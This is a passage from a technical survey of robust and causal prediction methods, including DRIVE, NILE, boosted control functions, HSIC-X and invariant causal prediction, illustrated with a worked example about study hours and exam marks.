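Qu and Kwon treat weak and invalid instruments as uncertainty about the training distribution. Their method, DRIVE, projects the outcome and covariates onto the instruments, then minimises the worst-case error over all distributions within a given distance of the projected data. This amounts to a form of two-stage least squares with a ridge penalty, which favours smaller coefficients. The method protects against errors in the model's assumptions, whereas the K-class guarantee concerns future interventions.

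A ridge penalty usually leaves a bias unless it shrinks as the sample grows. Qu and Kwon prove that DRIVE's estimate still converges to the structural coefficients if the instruments are valid and the penalty stays below a limit that depends on their strength. With valid instruments and unlimited data, the structural coefficients fit the projected data perfectly. The loss is the square root of the mean squared error and has a sharp corner there, so a moderate penalty cannot move the minimum. But with a single invalid instrument, the corner is at the wrong slope, 1.5 in the example, and a small penalty leaves the estimate there. In Qu and Kwon's simulations, DRIVE had much lower mean squared error than least squares and two-stage least squares when the instruments were moderately invalid.

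### Data augmentation as a substitute for instruments

Instruments are hard to find for images and text, but analysts often know of changes to the covariates that do not affect the outcome. For example, rotating a picture of a cat does not change its label. Training on such altered copies is a form of data augmentation. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, point out that the augmented data have the same distribution that an intervention on the covariates would produce. The random angle of rotation resembles an instrument because it changes the covariates, is independent of the confounder and has no direct effect on the outcome.

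Since the angle does not affect the outcome, it can't identify the causal function. Two-stage least squares only constrains the prediction not to depend on the angle, which many functions satisfy. Akbar and colleagues therefore add $\alpha$ times the least-squares loss to the two-stage objective. This gives a K-class objective with $\kappa = 1/(1+\alpha)$, for which they prove the matching worst-case guarantee with $\gamma = 1 + 1/\alpha$.

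For a linear model with normal variables, they also prove that augmentation never increases the average squared difference between the predictor and the causal function over the original covariate distribution. It reduces this difference only if it changes features that are related to the confounding. The average can hide a loss in one of the coefficients, however. Suppose that library loans $L$ reflect interest but do not affect marks:

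$$X = H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad L = H + \varepsilon_L, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Least squares gives coefficients of 1.67 for hours and 0.67 for loans. Adding increasing amounts of random noise to the loans moves the coefficients towards 2 and 0. The average squared difference falls from 2.67 to 2, as follows from the theorem, but the coefficient on hours moves further from its structural value of 1. After a timetable change of $t$ hours, the risk is $3 + t^2$ instead of $2.33 + 0.44t^2$. The augmentation protects against changes in library loans but makes the predictor more vulnerable to changes in hours.

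In Akbar and colleagues' simulations, which had 32 covariates and 2,048 observations, augmentation brought the estimates closer to the causal coefficients, and adding the K-class penalty brought them closer still. Two-stage least squares with the augmentation as instrument was unstable. The simulated augmentation used all 31 directions that leave the outcome unchanged, which amounts to knowing the causal coefficients up to a common factor, and few analysts will know that much.

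They also used 12 data sets from an optical device in which a hidden variable controls one light that affects the recorded image and another that affects the measured voltage. They added noise to the images, with covariance equal to a tenth of the images' covariance. Augmentation reduced the error relative to ordinary training, and the K-class version reduced it further. But the voltage depends on the image, so this noise is not clearly outcome-invariant. In a linear model, it would just shrink every coefficient by 9%. Most of the fitted models were quadratic, but part of the gain may still come from shrinkage.

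## Nonlinear models: control functions and independent instruments

The guarantees for anchor regression and K-class estimators assume linear equations. If the effect of study on marks is a curve, perhaps because each extra hour helps less, an instrument that would determine a slope can leave most of the curve undetermined. The analyst also needs a reason to believe the curve continues in a known way beyond the range of study hours in the training data.

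### One equation for many unknowns

Return to the example with two kinds of school,

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the other variables are normal. Two-stage least squares finds the slope by making the residual uncorrelated with $A$. Now let the analyst fit $f(x) = bx + c(x^2 - 3)$, to allow for a curve. The average of $X^2$ is 3 in both kinds of school, so the extra term averages zero in both, whatever $c$ is. The instrument still gives $b = 1$, but it contains no information about $c$. An error of 0.1 in $c$ would change the prediction by 2.2 marks for a pupil who studies five hours more than average.

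Estimating a curve with $k$ coefficients requires $k$ equations. If the number of compulsory hours took many values, the analyst could also require the residual to be uncorrelated with $A^2$, $A^3$ and so on. A binary instrument gives only one equation, no matter how the analyst transforms it.

### When the training data determine a robust predictor

Christiansen and colleagues ask when the training distribution alone determines a predictor whose worst-case risk is arbitrarily close to the lowest attainable. The predictor must achieve this in every model that fits the training data, since the analyst can't tell these models apart. The answer depends on what the interventions act on and whether they push the covariates outside their training range.

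| Interventions on | Covariates stay in the training range | Covariates leave the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates | Data identify $f$ | Data identify $f$, and $f$ extrapolates in a known way |
| Anchor | Data identify $f$ and $g$ | Data identify $f$ and $g$, and $f$ extrapolates in a known way |

Here $f$ is the causal function and $g$ describes how the anchor affects the covariates. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, anchor regression can find the minimax predictor in a linear model even when the data do not identify $f$.

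For interventions on the covariates, the result also requires either that at least one intervention removes the confounding or that all of them preserve it. In the first case, the causal function is minimax, so identifying it is enough. In the second, an analyst who knows $f$ can compute $Y - f(X)$ for every pupil, see how it varies with hours, and work out the distribution that a given timetable change would produce. Neither argument works for interventions that change the confounder's influence in an unknown way, as the earlier example with hours proportional to interest showed.

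A class of functions extrapolates in a known way if any two of its functions that agree on the training range agree everywhere. Weighted sums of a fixed list of functions usually qualify, as do smooth curves that continue as straight lines. The class of all continuous functions does not, and Proposition 4.7 shows that generalization outside the training range is then impossible. For any predictor and any bound, some model fits the training data but makes the predictor's worst-case risk exceed the lowest attainable worst-case risk by more than that bound.

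A limit on the steepness of the curve gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose an extra hour of study never changes the mark by more than one, and a lottery assigns up to two hours more than any pupil studied in training. Two curves that agree on the training range can then differ by at most four marks. By Proposition 4.5, using the wrong curve adds at most 16 to the worst-case risk if every intervention removes the confounding. If only some do, the bound is about 34 when $\xi$ has variance 5. Proposition 4.6 gives a similar bound with larger constants for interventions that preserve the confounding.

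Interventions on the anchor can be a problem even if $f$ is known to be linear. Suppose that training schools required between zero and ten hours and a new school requires fifteen. Pupils may study five hours more than at the strictest training school, or they may ignore the rule. The structural slope has the same risk either way, but the minimax slope depends on how far hours will shift. Proposition 4.9 shows that if $g$ can be any continuous function and there is confounding, every slope except the structural one may have a worst-case risk arbitrarily far above the best. Anchor regression avoids this problem by assuming that the anchor's effect is linear. The same problem arises when a categorical anchor takes a new value, because the training data do not limit the shift that the new value causes.

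### NILE: a curve that continues as a straight line

Christiansen and colleagues' method, the Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator (NILE), handles a single covariate and a single anchor. Inside the training range, it represents $f$ by a spline, a smooth curve built from $k$ basis functions. Outside that range, it extends the curve as a straight line with the slope the curve had at the edge.

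To obtain enough equations, NILE transforms the anchor with a separate set of $k$ basis functions and uses the results as instruments. Ordinary two-stage least squares would work badly here because, with as many instruments as observations, the instruments explain every variable perfectly and the estimate is the same as least squares. NILE therefore minimises the sum of three terms: the squared residuals, $\lambda$ times the part of them that the transformed anchor explains, and a penalty on curvature. It chooses $\lambda$ with the same kind of test that PULSE uses to choose $\kappa$.

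NILE's worst-case risk approaches the minimum as the sample grows if the spline class contains the true function, the transformed anchor identifies all $k$ coefficients, and at least one intervention removes the confounding (Proposition 5.1). Because of the last condition, NILE is designed to estimate the causal function rather than a compromise between causal and least-squares predictions.

In simulations with 200 observations, Christiansen and colleagues compared NILE with a least-squares spline that also extrapolated linearly and with NPREGIV, a nonparametric instrumental-variables method. They tested each method by setting the covariate to fixed values inside and outside the training range.

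- Without confounding, NILE and least squares gave nearly identical predictions.
- With stronger confounding, least squares became more biased and NILE had the lowest error under strong interventions.
- NPREGIV was slightly better than NILE inside the training range but much worse outside it.

Every simulated function continued as a straight line beyond the bulk of the data, as the method assumes, so the simulations did not test what happens when that assumption is wrong. The method is also hard to extend to several covariates, because the splines then require a lot of computation even in low dimensions.

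### Control functions

A control function uses the part of the covariates that the instrument does not explain. In the school example, the analyst regresses hours on the type of school and keeps the residual,

$$V = X - A = H + \varepsilon_X.$$

This is how much more a pupil studies than is usual at their school. Pupils with a high $V$ tend to be more interested, and here the average of $\xi = 2H + \varepsilon_Y$ given $V$ is exactly $V$. Therefore

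$$E[Y \mid X, V] = f(X) + V,$$

and a regression of marks on $X$ and $V$ returns the structural slope of 1.

This approach also recovers a curve from two kinds of school. Among pupils who study $x$ hours, those at schools with short hours have $V = x + 1$, those at schools with long hours have $V = x - 1$, and the first group averages two marks more. Both groups study equally long, so the difference must come from interest, and each unit of $V$ is worth one mark. Subtracting $V$ from the average marks leaves $f(x)$ at every $x$, whatever its shape.

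The control function $\gamma$ is the function of $V$ that stands for the confounder, here $V$ itself. With only two kinds of school, the analyst has to assume that $\gamma$ is linear, because otherwise one could add $\cos(\pi X)$ to $f$ and $\cos(\pi V)$ to $\gamma$ without changing the fit. $X$ and $V$ always differ by exactly one, so the two terms cancel for every pupil. The method also assumes that $V$ has the same relation to interest at all schools. This assumption would fail if a strict timetable left keen pupils less time for extra study.

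### Boosted control functions

With several covariates there may be too few instruments to identify the causal function at all. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, show that a robust predictor can still exist and that the training data can determine it. Their model is

$$X = MZ + V, \qquad Y = f(X) + U,$$

where the exogenous variables $Z$ are independent of $U$ and $V$, and test distributions differ from training only in the distribution of $Z$. As with an anchor, the analyst needs $Z$ only in training, and $Z$ may also affect the outcome directly, as long as the effect is linear and the projectability condition holds.

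Suppose the timetable adds the same number of hours $Z$ to maths ($X_1$) and languages ($X_2$), and $Y$ is the maths mark:

$$X_1 = Z + V_1, \qquad X_2 = Z + V_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + V_1 + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Pupils who choose to do extra maths are keener on it, so $V_1$ affects the mark directly as well as through $X_1$. Let $Z$, $V_1$, $V_2$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ be independent with variance 1. Then $f = X_1$ with $\gamma = V_1$ and $f = 2X_1 - X_2$ with $\gamma = V_2$ fit the training data equally well, because $X_1 - X_2 = V_1 - V_2$. The training data therefore do not identify the causal function.

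The difference between maths and language hours does not depend on the timetable, however, and it says something about a pupil's interest in maths. The boosted control function adds the best prediction of $\gamma(V)$ from such unaffected combinations of covariates:

$$f_\star(x) = f(x) + E[\gamma(V) \mid R^\top X = R^\top x].$$

The columns of $R$ span the directions in which $Z$ does not move the covariates. In the example, the average of $V_1$ given $X_1 - X_2$ is $(X_1 - X_2)/2$, so the prediction is $1.5X_1 - 0.5X_2$. Starting from the other pair, $2X_1 - X_2$ and $V_2$, gives the same prediction.

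| Predictor | Weight on maths hours | Weight on language hours | Risk if the timetable adds $t$ to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Least squares | 1.67 | −0.33 | $1.22 + 0.11t^2$ |
| Boosted control function | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Anchor regression with a very large penalty approaches the same coefficients in this linear case. The boosted control function extends the idea to nonlinear $f$.

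#### Why weaker forms of invariance fail

Gnecco and colleagues require the whole distribution of the prediction error to stay the same under every allowed distribution of $Z$. Many methods check only that the error averages zero at each value of $Z$ in training. This check is enough for linear functions, but a flexible function can pass it by accident.

In their example, which fits the schools well, hours $X = Z + V$ have no effect on marks $Y = V + U$, where $U$ and $V$ are uniform between −1 and 1. Five twelfths of pupils attend schools with $Z = 1$, five twelfths attend schools with $Z = -1$, and the remaining sixth attend schools with $Z = 0$. A predictor that returns $X - 1$ for positive $X$ and $X + 1$ otherwise recovers $V$ exactly where $Z$ is $1$ or $-1$. Where $Z = 0$, it is always off by one mark, apart from $U$, but the errors in the two directions cancel on average. Its training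 risk is $1/2$, compared with $2/3$ for the structural function. If every school adopts $Z = 0$, the predictor's risk rises to $4/3$, although no pupil's hours lie outside the training range.

Without the middle schools, the error would even be independent of $Z$ in training. The failure would appear only when a school introduced a timetable absent from the training data.

#### Identification and optimality

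The training data identify the boosted control function under either of two sets of conditions. For a continuous instrument, $f$ and $\gamma$ must be differentiable, and the possible pairs $(V, Z)$ must fill a convex region. For a categorical instrument, $\gamma$ must be linear, and the same covariate values must be possible in different categories, as in the comparison of pupils with equal hours. These overlapping categories must also differ in every direction in which $Z$ moves the covariates.

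The boosted control function has the smallest worst-case risk of all functions in the permitted class (Theorem 15), provided that some allowed distributions of $Z$ make the covariates almost uninformative about $\gamma(V)$, apart from the unaffected combinations. For example, if the timetable varies enormously between schools, a pupil's hours mostly reflect the school, and only the difference between subjects is still informative about interest in maths. No predictor can have a risk below 1.5 in that limit, and the boosted control function achieves this risk whatever the distribution of $Z$. Gnecco and colleagues prove that normal instruments with unlimited variance satisfy the condition if all noise is jointly normal, or if $\gamma$ is bounded and $V$ has a density. If the shifts extend the training range, the functions in the class must also extrapolate in a known way.

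The accuracy lost on unshifted data is due to predicting $\gamma(V)$ from the unaffected combinations instead of all covariates. In the example, this loss is $1.5 - 1.33 = 0.17$.

#### Estimation and experiments

The estimation proceeds in three steps.

1. Regress the covariates on $Z$, with a penalty on the number of independent directions in $M$. This gives estimates of $V$ and $R$.
2. Fit $\gamma$ to the outcome using $V$, subtract it, fit $f$ to the remainder using $X$, subtract that from the outcome, and repeat. Gnecco and colleagues call this algorithm ControlTwicing. It works with any regression method, such as random forests or neural networks.
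3. Regress the fitted $\gamma(V)$ on $R^\top X$ and add the result to $f$.

Mistakes in the first step matter most when the instrument moves the covariates only slightly in some direction. The regression may then misclassify an affected combination of covariates as unaffected. In a separate simulation, Gnecco and colleagues found that the estimated directions converged much more slowly when the smallest effect was weak.

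In another simulation, with ten covariates, five instruments and 1,000 observations, the instruments' standard deviation was up to ten times as large in the test data. The boosted control function's error stayed roughly constant and close to the theoretical optimum. It was lower than the true causal function's error because the method also used the stable information about the confounder. Least squares had a lower error without a shift when the instruments moved the covariates in many directions, but its error rose as the shifts grew.

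The real-data experiment used house values in 20,640 Californian districts, with latitude and longitude as $Z$. The methods were trained on some regions and tested on others. The boosted control function had lower error than least squares in three of the splits, such as training on the north and testing on the south, and similar error in the rest. The ten repetitions of each split drew new subsamples from the same regions, so they do not show how much the results would vary across other geographical shifts. The model also assumes that average income, house age and the other covariates change linearly with latitude and longitude.

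### Independence instead of zero correlation

The causal function's residual is independent of a valid instrument, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated with it. *Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) uses independence to identify functions that cannot be identified from zero correlation alone.

In the earlier case, average hours are the same everywhere, but half the schools hold a lottery with variance 4. The average residuals contain no information about the slope, but the residual variances do.

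| Slope | Residual variance without lottery | Residual variance with lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 (least squares) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

In general the two variances differ by $4(1-b)^2$, so only the structural slope makes the residual independent of the type of school.

The analyst can also use independence to determine the curvature, which the binary timetable left undetermined. With $c = 0.1$, the residual variance is 4.36 at schools with long hours and 5.96 at schools with short hours, so the analyst can reject that curve. If interest didn't confound the relation, the residual would have the same distribution at both kinds of school for every $c$, and the analyst couldn't reject any curve this way. Whether independence identifies the function can therefore depend on noise that the analyst can't observe.

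The stronger condition, independence, can also mislead. Suppose that marks at schools without a lottery contain extra noise with variance 1, perhaps because teachers there mark less consistently. The residual from the true structural slope then varies more at those schools, and only slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 equalize the variances. If all variables are normal, an analyst who requires independence will reject the true slope and accept both wrong ones. In a large sample, the extra noise would not affect two-stage least squares with a valid instrument that shifts average hours.

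#### HSIC-X and its generalization guarantee

The method, HSIC-X, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the residual and the instrument. With a suitable kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two observations, HSIC is zero only if the residual and the instrument are independent. The analyst can use any model that gradient descent can train. Adding a constant to the prediction doesn't affect independence, so the method sets the intercept afterwards to make the average residual zero.

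The objective is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Saengkyongam and colleagues start from the least-squares fit, then test whether the final residuals are independent of the instrument. If the test rejects independence, they restart from random values. Their consistency theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the true minimum, which the restarts do not guarantee.

A variant, HSIC-X-pen, adds the prediction error to the objective, with the largest weight at which the independence test still passes. When many functions satisfy independence, it favours the most accurate one, as the boosted control function does.

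By Theorem 4.1, a predictor whose residual is independent of the instrument has the same expected loss under every new distribution of the instrument within the training support. By Theorem 4.2, the most accurate such predictor is also minimax if at least one allowed intervention meets two conditions. The intervention must remove the confounding of the covariates that the instrument affects, conditional on the other covariates, and it must leave the range of the covariates unchanged.

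That last condition is demanding. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that when the instrument affects the covariates only additively, changing its distribution generally cannot remove the confounding. The theorem then applies only if the affected covariates have no hidden confounder. The boosted control function covers additive instruments by letting their variance grow without limit, which requires an assumption about extrapolation.

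#### Experiments with HSIC-X

Saengkyongam and colleagues first simulated instruments that changed the variance of a covariate and, in some settings, its mean. With 1,000 observations, HSIC-X estimated the causal function more accurately than two-stage least squares in almost all settings. The gain was largest for a nonlinear function with a binary instrument, where zero correlation does not identify the function. Starting the search at the true parameters made little difference, so poor local solutions were not a serious problem in these models. With neural networks, HSIC-X also had lower errors than DeepIV and DeepGMM, two instrumental-variables methods that use only average residuals.

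The simulation of prediction under shifts used an instrument that switched off one confounder at high values and never affected a second. HSIC-X-pen was much more stable than least squares and anchor regression as high values of the instrument became more common. Under small shifts, it also had lower error than the causal function because it used the second confounder. The simulation includes the kind of intervention that Theorem 4.2 requires.

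They then returned to Card's data on schooling and wages, where PULSE's test had accepted least squares. They estimated the effect of a year of education on the logarithm of the wage for 3,010 young men.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

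The HSIC-X interval excludes the least-squares estimate, which suggests confounding that the weaker test could not detect. But the interval relies on the unexplained part of wages having the same spread and shape near colleges and far from them, after adjustment for observed background. If wages vary more in college towns for other reasons, the narrower interval may miss the true effect.

### Which assumptions each method needs

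| | NILE | Boosted control function | HSIC-X-pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of instrument on covariates | Must identify every spline coefficient | Linear shift | Any form |
| Direct effect on the outcome | None | Linear, if projectable | None |
| Causal function identified | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Test data beyond the training range | Linear continuation | Needs a known form of extrapolation | Not covered |
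| Minimax if the interventions include | One that removes confounding | Shifts of unlimited variance, under conditions on the noise | One that removes confounding of the affected covariates |

The boosted control function is the most natural choice for an analyst with a few regions that differ in their averages, provided that no covariate is an effect of the outcome, a case Gnecco and colleagues leave to future work. HSIC-X suits an instrument that changes the spread of the covariates, and NILE suits a single covariate that will move beyond its training range.

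### Methods from 2026

*TabCF* (2026) combines control functions with tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained on many synthetic data sets. These models can predict the distribution of an outcome in a new data set without further training, but on their own, their predictions are biased by confounding in the data. *TabCF* uses the control function to correct for this and aims to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under an intervention. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) extends spectral deconfounding to boosted trees by changing the loss so that boosting learns more slowly along the directions where dense confounding tends to lie.

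*Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual role of an instrument by using environments that change how the confounder affects the outcome. The covariates need not shift, but the causal effect must be linear and the same in every environment.

Suppose anxiety affects marks more at some schools than at others, and pupils who study unusually little or unusually much are the most anxious. Among pupils who study the same number of hours, the difference in average marks between the two kinds of school depends only on anxiety, because the effect of study cancels. If this difference is the same for pupils who study five hours more than average and pupils who study five hours less, the two groups are equally anxious on average. Any difference between their average marks at the same kind of school is then due to the ten extra hours of study.

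The method requires that these differences between environments determine the confounding bias. Schur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this from observational data, but they prove that a small violation causes only a small bias as long as the covariates still vary enough among observations with the same difference. The original example with normally distributed interest fails this last requirement. Expected interest rises linearly with hours, so there are no pupils to compare who have the same expected interest but different hours.

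## Invariant causal prediction with hidden confounders or a wrong model

The methods of the last section require an instrument that the analyst has identified in advance. In invariant causal prediction, the analyst starts with only a list of covariates and data from several environments, such as regions or years, and tries to find the outcome's parents by testing which sets of covariates are invariant.

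### The algorithm and its guarantee

Peters and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. For every subset of the covariates, including the empty set, test at level $\alpha$ whether the regression of the outcome on that subset has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Output the covariates that appear in all of them.

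A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.

This example uses the model without a confounder, $Y = X + \varepsilon_Y$ and $D = Y + \varepsilon_D$, and data from two regions. Pupils in the second region study one hour more on average, and universities there may also make every pupil one extra offer. With unlimited data, the test gives these results.

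| Covariates | Regions differ in hours only | Regions differ in hours and offers |
|---|---|---|
| None | reject | reject |
| Hours | accept | accept |
| Offers | reject | reject |
| Hours and offers | accept | reject |

The output is hours in both cases. When universities behave the same way in both regions, the larger set also passes, but the intersection still excludes offers.

By Theorem 1 of Peters and colleagues, the output contains only parents with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The output is the intersection of all accepted sets, so a non-parent can enter only if the test rejects the true parent set. Errors in the other tests cannot add a non-parent, so the analyst does not need to correct for testing many sets. Combining the confidence intervals from all accepted sets gives intervals for the causal coefficients with coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$.

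The guarantee assumes a linear equation for the outcome, with noise that is independent of the parents and has the same distribution in every environment. Hidden causes of the outcome are allowed if they are unrelated to the observed parents and don't change between environments. The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the environments. The analyst can also create environments by splitting one data set, as long as the split doesn't depend on the outcome, its effects or a hidden confounder.

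In 100 simulated settings, the output of invariant causal prediction contained a non-parent in at most about 5% of data sets, while every rival method exceeded 40% in some settings. Because it is cautious, it was less often the best method at recovering the exact parent set, ranking first in 23 settings compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits non-normal noise.

### Why the output can be a poor set of predictors

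The theorem does not guarantee that the output contains all the parents, or even that it is invariant. Suppose the analyst also records the compulsory hours $R$ set by each school, with $X = R + \varepsilon_X$, and the regions differ only in average compulsory hours. Either $R$ or $X$ alone is enough to explain the difference in marks, so $\{R\}$ and $\{X\}$ both pass the test. Their intersection is empty, so the analyst can only predict the average mark. If $R$ has variance 1 within each region, that prediction has risk 3, or $3 + t^2$ if hours shift by $t$, whereas regression on $X$ has risk 1 in both cases.

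More varied environments help the method find parents. If pupils in a third region study longer for reasons unrelated to the timetable, compulsory hours alone fail the test and the output becomes hours studied. Peters and colleagues prove that the output contains every parent if each covariate has its own intervention that changes its mean or variance. A single intervention is usually enough if it acts on the youngest parent, meaning one that influences no other parent, and all the other parents influence it directly.

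Their analysis of 4,739 American pupils shows how few predictors may remain in the intersection of the accepted sets. The outcome was whether a pupil obtained a bachelor's degree, and the two environments were pupils living nearer to and farther from a four-year college. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets. Only the 90% confidence intervals for the pupil's test score and for having a father without a college degree excluded zero.

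An analyst interested in prediction could instead use the accepted set with the lowest error. In the first example, when only hours differ between regions, this set is hours and offers, and its risk is 0.5 instead of 1. But a set that passes the test in the training environments may not be a stable blanket, which Kühne and colleagues require to be invariant after deployment too.

### Hidden confounders

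In the study of American pupils, family encouragement could raise both test scores and the chance of a degree. Such a confounder can make the true parent set fail the test. Put interest back into the school example and keep the record of compulsory hours:

$$X = R + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The regions again differ only in average compulsory hours. Actual hours are the only observed parent of marks, but they fail the test on their own because their relation to marks changes with the timetable, as shown earlier. Compulsory hours pass, alone and together with actual hours, so the method returns compulsory hours, which influence marks only indirectly.

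| Predictor | Risk if compulsory hours change | Risk if hours rise by $t$ for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ (the output) | 11 | $11 + t^2$ |
| $2X - R$ (most predictive invariant set) | 3 | $3 + t^2$ |
| $X$ (structural coefficient) | 5 | 5 |

A predictor built on the output has constant risk under the kind of shift seen in training, but it is the least accurate of the three predictors. The most predictive invariant set does better than the structural coefficient until a different kind of shift exceeds 1.41 hours.

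Proposition 5, in Appendix C of Peters and colleagues, limits how wrong the output can be by showing that, even with hidden confounders, the output contains only direct or indirect causes (ancestors) of the outcome. It assumes that the data contain no independences beyond those implied by the graph, and that the test detects any difference in the outcome's conditional distribution, linear or not.

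The proof starts from an invariant set that includes non-ancestors of the outcome and removes one that influences no other member of the set. This opens no path between the environment and the outcome. If two arrows on a path meet at the removed variable, the path is now blocked there. Otherwise, an arrow on the path leads out of the variable. Following the arrows from there can't reach the outcome, because the variable is not its ancestor, or the environment, because nothing influences it. Two arrows must therefore meet further along the path, which is blocked at that point because neither the meeting point nor anything it influences is in the set. Repeating the removal leaves an invariant set of ancestors that contains the output.

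If nobody records compulsory hours, no set passes. An empty output can therefore mean that no set passed, that the empty set passed, or that several sets passed but no variable was in all of them. The analyst should check which of these happened, because in the last case an accurate invariant predictor may be available.

### A change in the outcome's own equation

Suppose one region sets a harder exam. No choice of covariates can block the region's direct influence on the mark, so with enough data the test rejects every set. The causal guarantee still holds, because an empty output contains no false parents, but the output provides no covariates for a predictor. Anchor regression can still help because it does not need an invariant set.

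If the outcome's equation changed in at most $V$ environments, the analyst can accept a set whenever it passes the invariance test with some $V$ environments left out. The true parents still pass with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The approach needs several environments, because with only two, leaving one out leaves nothing to compare and the empty set always passes.

### Linear tests and nonlinear data

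Suppose marks $Y$ rise more slowly as hours $X$ increase, with $Y = X - 0.1X^2 + \varepsilon_Y$. If hours are normal with variance 1, the best straight line has slope 1 in a region where average hours are 0, and slope 0.6 in a region where they are 2. A test that compares the two lines will reject hours, although hours are the only cause and their effect is the same in both regions.

Rejecting every set is a fairly safe failure because the analyst can tell from it that the model is wrong. Peters and colleagues used this signal when they searched for causes of gene activity in yeast. They made a prediction for a gene only if at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. Six of the eight predictions they could check against experiments were correct. When they lowered the threshold to 0.01, nine of 21 were correct.

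The failure is more dangerous when the test rejects the right set and accepts a wrong one. Suppose the covariates include a copy of the mark with small transcription errors. The copy alone predicts the mark almost perfectly in both regions, so a test on a limited sample will usually accept it. If a linear test also rejects hours and the empty set, every accepted set contains the copy, and the output is the copy, which is a descendant of the outcome. Proposition 5 does not rule this out because it assumes the test makes no errors.

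Christina Heinze-Deml, Jonas Peters and Nicolai Meinshausen extended the method to nonlinear models in 2018. One of their tests fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and compares the distribution of its residuals between environments. This test would accept hours in the example above. It still assumes additive noise, so it can reject the true parents if marks vary more among pupils who study longer.

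Outcomes such as passing or failing have the same problem. If the probability of passing is $p$, the residual variance is $p(1-p)$, so it changes with hours even if nothing is wrong. For such outcomes, Peters and colleagues suggest comparing only the average residuals. Lucas Kook and co-authors developed a more general version with transformation models, which describe the outcome's distribution after an unknown increasing transformation and cover counts, ordered grades and censored survival times. They test whether the score residual, the quantity used in distributional anchor regression, is related to the environment after accounting for the covariates.

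### Weak tests

In a small sample, the most predictive accepted set can include a variable that the intersection of accepted sets leaves out. Suppose there are 100 pupils in each region, mean hours differ by one between the regions, and universities in the second region make 0.2 extra offers per pupil. At the 5% level, a test for a difference in the intercept would accept hours and offers together in about 85% of samples. An analyst who picks the most accurate accepted set would then rely on offers, and a later shift of five offers would raise the risk to about 6.75. The intersection would still exclude offers if hours alone also passed the test.

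Wrong acceptances make the output smaller. If the test fails to reject the empty set, the output is empty, and the predictor has the unlimited risk that comes with a missing parent. So with a correct model and little data, invariant causal prediction protects against using a descendant but not against leaving out a cause.

### Invariant ancestry search

Invariant ancestry search, which Phillip Mogensen, Nikolaj Thams and Jonas Peters proposed in 2022, recovers some of the variables that the intersection leaves out. It finds minimally invariant sets, which stop being invariant if any members are removed, and outputs their union. In the example where compulsory and actual hours each explain the difference between regions, the intersection is empty but the union contains both.

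The union contains only ancestors because, by the proof of Proposition 5, any invariant set with a non-ancestor contains a smaller invariant set and so is not minimal. But the method loses the protection against weak tests, so it needs tests that reliably reject sets that are not invariant. If the test rejects the empty set but wrongly accepts offers alone, offers count as a minimal set and enter the output.

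### Estimating causal coefficients despite confounding

For data with hidden confounders, Peters and colleagues propose requiring that, for some coefficient vector $\gamma$, the distribution of $Y - \gamma^\top X$ be the same in every environment. HSIC-X uses the same condition, with the environment as the instrument. If the environments do not affect the confounder or the outcome's equation, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the output again contains only parents. This holds even if some covariates are effects of the outcome. If one environment adds independent noise to the covariates in every direction, the condition determines all the coefficients, regardless of their number.

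The difficulty is computational. Least squares does not find $\gamma$ under confounding, so the analyst has to try many values. With ten coefficients and ten candidate values for each, there are ten billion combinations.

The causal Dantzig, which Dominik Rothenhäusler, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2019, avoids the search by assuming a linear model and interventions that add independent shifts to the covariates. The average product of each covariate with the causal residual is then the same in every environment. Subtracting the equations for two environments removes the confounding:

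$$\left(E_2[XX^\top] - E_1[XX^\top]\right)\beta = E_2[XY] - E_1[XY].$$

Causal regularization, described earlier, approaches the same solution under these assumptions.

Let hours and offers be the covariates and interest the hidden confounder. In the second region, lotteries add independent noise with variance 4 to both hours and offers. The equation becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}\beta = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

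which gives 1 for hours and 0 for offers, the structural values. Least squares in the first region gives 0.5 and 0.75. If the second region had a lottery only for hours, the matrix would have no inverse and the data would not determine both coefficients. A matrix that is close to having no inverse makes the estimates very imprecise.

### Partial invariance when the outcome's equation changes

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the outcome's equation to change but rely on the equation for an effect of the outcome staying the same. Their method is for outcomes with a few categories and needs unlabelled data from the new setting.

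Suppose that among pupils who study ten hours, those who pass the exam receive four university offers on average and those who fail receive one. A new region has a different exam, and nobody knows the results yet, but pupils there who study ten hours have received 3.1 offers on average. If $p$ is their probability of passing, then

$$3.1 = 4p + 1(1-p),$$

so $p = 0.7$. The analyst learns the averages of 4 and 1 from labelled training data and the average of 3.1 from the new region. Repeating this for every number of hours gives a complete predictor, which uses an individual pupil's hours but not that pupil's offers.

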